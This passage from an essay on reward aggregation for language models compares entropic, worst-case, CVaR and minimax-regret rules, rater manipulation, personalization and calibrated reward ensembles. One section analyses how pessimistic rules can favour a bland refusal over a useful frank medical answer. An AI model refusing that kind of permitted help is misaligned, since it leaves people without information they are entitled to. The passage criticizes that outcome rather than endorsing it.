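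Using individual ratings avoids the need to define groups but gives a single rater a lot of power. Suppose four people rate an answer 9 and a fifth rates it 6, while everyone rates the alternative 7. At β = 0.1, the first answer wins with an entropic value of 8.32 against 7. But if the fifth person prefers the alternative and knows how the rule works, they can rate the first answer 0. Its entropic value then falls to 6.44 and it loses. Its mean falls only to 7.2, so mean reranking would still select it. Under the worst-case rule, an exaggerated low rating vetoes an answer whenever the alternative has no rating that low. Paid raters have little reason to exaggerate, but users might if their own feedback decided which answers they get.

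CVaR limits any one rater's influence by averaging a fixed share of the ratings, starting from the lowest. With 100 raters and a share of 20%, no rater can have more than five times the weight they would have in an average of all the ratings. Lowering a rating that is already in the bottom 20% from 6 to 0 reduces the answer's score by 0.3 points.

### Bland answers and refusals

Critics can object that pessimistic rules reward vague answers, because almost any specific answer will annoy someone. In the tutoring experiment described earlier, a worst-case rule did lead to increasingly generic replies.

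How serious the problem is depends on β. Suppose 80% of users rate a frank answer 9 and 20% rate it 1, while everyone rates a polite refusal 4. At β = 0.2, the frank answer scores 6.09 and is chosen over the refusal, which scores 4. At β = 1, DARC's default, the frank answer's score drops to 2.61 and the refusal is chosen.

How a pessimistic rule treats a refusal depends on who rates it. Someone who urgently needs to know whether two medicines interact might give the refusal a very low score, and the rule would then penalize it. Paid raters judging other people's questions lose nothing when the model declines to answer, so a panel made up only of them could make refusals look safer than they are.

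A possible reply is that DARC-ε uses spread only to choose among nearly equal answers. Zou and colleagues' human ratings give this some support. On the fifth of prompts where raters disagreed least about the baseline's answer, DARC-ε tied with the baseline on 80 of 100. On the fifth where they disagreed most, it won on 51, tied on 45 and lost on four. If DARC-ε had often chosen answers that people found empty, it would probably have lost more often.

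The reply is weak as a general defense, though, because "nearly equal" refers to the entropic value, which already includes a penalty for disagreement. In the refusal example, the frank answer is 1.39 points behind at β = 1. DARC-ε considers only answers within 0.25 points of the best, so it excludes the frank one. A developer could avoid this by requiring the candidates to have nearly equal means, which would exclude the refusal because its mean is 3.4 points lower than the frank answer's.

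### What a single answer rules out

All the rules so far show everyone the same answer, which limits how fair the rules can be. Suppose two groups of equal size rate three answers, X, Y and Z. The table also includes a coin toss between X and Y, with the average result for each group.

| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Lower of the two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | **5** | 0 | 10 |
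| Y | 0 | 10 | **5** | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Coin toss between X and Y | 5 | 5 | **5** | **5** | **5** |

Mean reranking gives X and Y the same score. The worst-case rule picks Z, and so does the entropic rule at any β above about 0.08. But both groups have a higher expected rating from the coin toss between X and Y than from Z. No other lottery over the three answers gives the group with the lower expected rating more than the toss does. If a lottery picks Z with probability r, the two groups' expected ratings average 5 − r, so the lower one can't exceed 5, which is what each group expects from the toss.

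After the coin lands, one group still gets a 0. A rule based only on the final ratings scores the toss the same as X or Y alone, because the result is always half 10s and half 0s. The entropic value at β = 0.1 is 3.8 in each case. Whether the toss is fairer depends on whether people are owed a fair chance or an acceptable result. A fair chance seems enough for a poem request, but Z is the better choice for medical advice, where a 0 could mean serious harm.

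The case for the toss is stronger when the same disagreement comes up on many prompts. Alternating between X and Y then gives each group an average of 5, while the worst-case rule gives both groups a 4 every time. Some methods assign probabilities to the answers instead of choosing a single one, including the robust method that Ahmed and colleagues tested on simulated raters.

The last column of the table compares the options by regret. A group's regret is the rating of its favorite available answer minus the rating of the answer it gets. Group 1 could have had a 10, so its regret is 0 with X, 10 with Y and 6 with Z. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021), a paper on the decision theory behind the dispute, lists it beside maximin as a standard rule for choosing without probabilities and credits it to the statistician Leonard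 Savage. The rule picks Z among the single answers and the toss when lotteries are allowed.

Minimax regret has an advantage over the worst-case rule when some people dislike every answer. Suppose one answer gets a 9 from Group 1 and a 2 from Group 2, and another gets a 4 and a 3. The worst-case rule picks the second because its lowest score is higher. Minimax regret picks the first because it leaves Group 2 only one point below its best available score, while the second would leave Group 1 five points below its own. Because regret compares each rater's scores only with that rater's own best, a harsh grader who takes the same number of points off every answer has no extra influence.

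The drawback is that regret depends on which other answers are in the pool. Without Y, Group 2's highest available rating is 4. The largest regret is then 4 for X and 6 for Z, so the rule picks X. Adding Y makes the rule switch to Z, even though it never picks Y.

### Giving different people different answers

If the system knows who is asking, it can show X to Group 1 and Y to Group 2, and everyone gets an answer they rate 10. This beats every rule that shows everyone the same answer, at least by the ratings. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalization can reinforce biases and create echo chambers. People may rate an answer highly because it flatters their opinions, which is a good reason not to personalize answers to factual questions about politics.

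Another option is to show both X and Y. This suits brainstorming and advice, where readers can take what they want from each. But reading both takes longer, and ratings of separate answers don't measure how much people would like getting the two together.

Halpern and colleagues propose a way to prepare for any of these options. They replace the single reward model with a weighted set of reward functions that reproduces how people split. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of functions that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer one answer, seven of ten equally weighted functions should score it higher. They measure error by the average squared difference between the two shares. A single reward function always scores one answer higher, which makes its share 0% or 100%, so its squared error on this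 pair is at least 0.3², or 0.09.

The set of reward functions can be fairly small. One way to build it is to draw k people at random and use each person's preferences as one function. If a share p of the population prefers an answer, the expected squared error of the sample's share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 functions therefore has a squared error of at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. Developers don't observe anyone's full preferences, so Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time, each on the errors left by the previous ones. Their sets had lower error than the best possible single reward function.

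They describe three ways to use such a set once a separate language model has been trained on each function. The system can show answers from all the models or combine them into one statement. It can let users choose the model that suits them. Or it can pick a model at random, with probability proportional to its weight. This last option is a lottery like the coin toss, so if 20% of people want a different kind of answer, that kind appears about 20% of the time.

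Like Bradley–Terry scores, calibration ignores how strongly each person prefers an answer. Many different populations can also produce the same shares. If half of people prefer blunt answers and half prefer short ones, the data on those two comparisons don't show whether they are the same half. A function in the set may therefore represent a combination of tastes that no real person has.

Halpern and colleagues also want the set to exclude outliers, which are functions that disagree with people unusually often. They prove that removing outliers worsens calibration only by a limited amount. The guarantee is strongest when people mostly agree. If the best single function disagrees with people on 5% of comparisons and the set is almost perfectly calibrated, removing functions that disagree on more than about 55% adds at most 10 percentage points to the typical error. If the best function disagrees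 on 20%, removing those that disagree on more than about 80% can add as much as 33 points. Removing outliers can drop unusual opinions altogether, whereas the worst-case rule can let them decide the outcome.

### Who sets the level of pessimism

Someone still has to choose β or the size of the penalty that replaces it. Ahmed and colleagues say that domain experts or users generally choose the equivalent setting in their method. Zou and colleagues tune theirs, but tuning requires a target, and a target such as their Tradeoff score already includes a judgment about how bad disagreement is.

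In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the setting adjustable by training one model that takes a risk level as an input. Training aims to improve the model's worst answers to each prompt, and the risk level sets what share of answers that covers. A level of 0.2 means the worst 20%. The single model nearly matched models trained separately for each level. On a test of harmlessness at 0.2, a level it hadn't seen in training, it scored 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained for that level.

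The paper leaves open how users or designers should choose the CVaR level, and notes that no field using CVaR seems to have an accepted procedure for this. It suggests estimating the level from people's choices. It also recommends that safety policy limit the available range, and that areas such as medicine and law use a validated interval and record each choice. Letting users control the setting is more reasonable here because the risk comes from variation among one model's answers, not from disagreement among people, and a user who accepts a higher chance of a poor answer often bears the consequences.

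A user has a weaker claim to choose β when β trades their own satisfaction against other people's. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses*, a paper on pollution rules, treats a similar choice as a policy decision for regulators. Another option is to ask the public. Shimamoto and colleagues asked Americans to choose between health programs that gave different numbers of healthy years to the richest and poorest fifths of the population. The median respondent weighted a health gain for the poorest fifth six to seven times as heavily as the same gain for the richest fifth.

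But few respondents held views close to that median. About 41% preferred a smaller gap even when both groups got fewer healthy years, and 33% favored gains for the rich. Another 21% gave extra but limited weight to the poor, as the entropic value does. Only 4% cared solely about the worst-off, and 1% solely about the total. The largest group's choice resembles DARC's earlier choice of D over C under a cap on the risk premium. Fewer than half of the 965 people surveyed gave answers consistent enough to classify, so these shares are uncertain.

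A survey's value of β can't be applied directly to a rating scale, because the units differ. The median in the US survey was about 0.1 per year of healthy life. *Inequality Aversion in Health*, a Norwegian survey, found a median of 0.05, but its two sets of questions gave inconsistent values for the same people, so a single β may not describe how people think about inequality.

A developer could put Fleurbaey and Zambrano's question directly to users. If two people both rate an answer 7, how many points may one of them lose so that the other can gain without limit? A reply of two points implies a β of ln(2)/2, or about 0.35, which selects C in the earlier table, while a reply of one point implies a β of about 0.69, which selects B. Fleurbaey and Zambrano expect this wording to make people more averse to inequality than the usual questions do, so a developer should ask in more than one way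 and publish the wording with the result.
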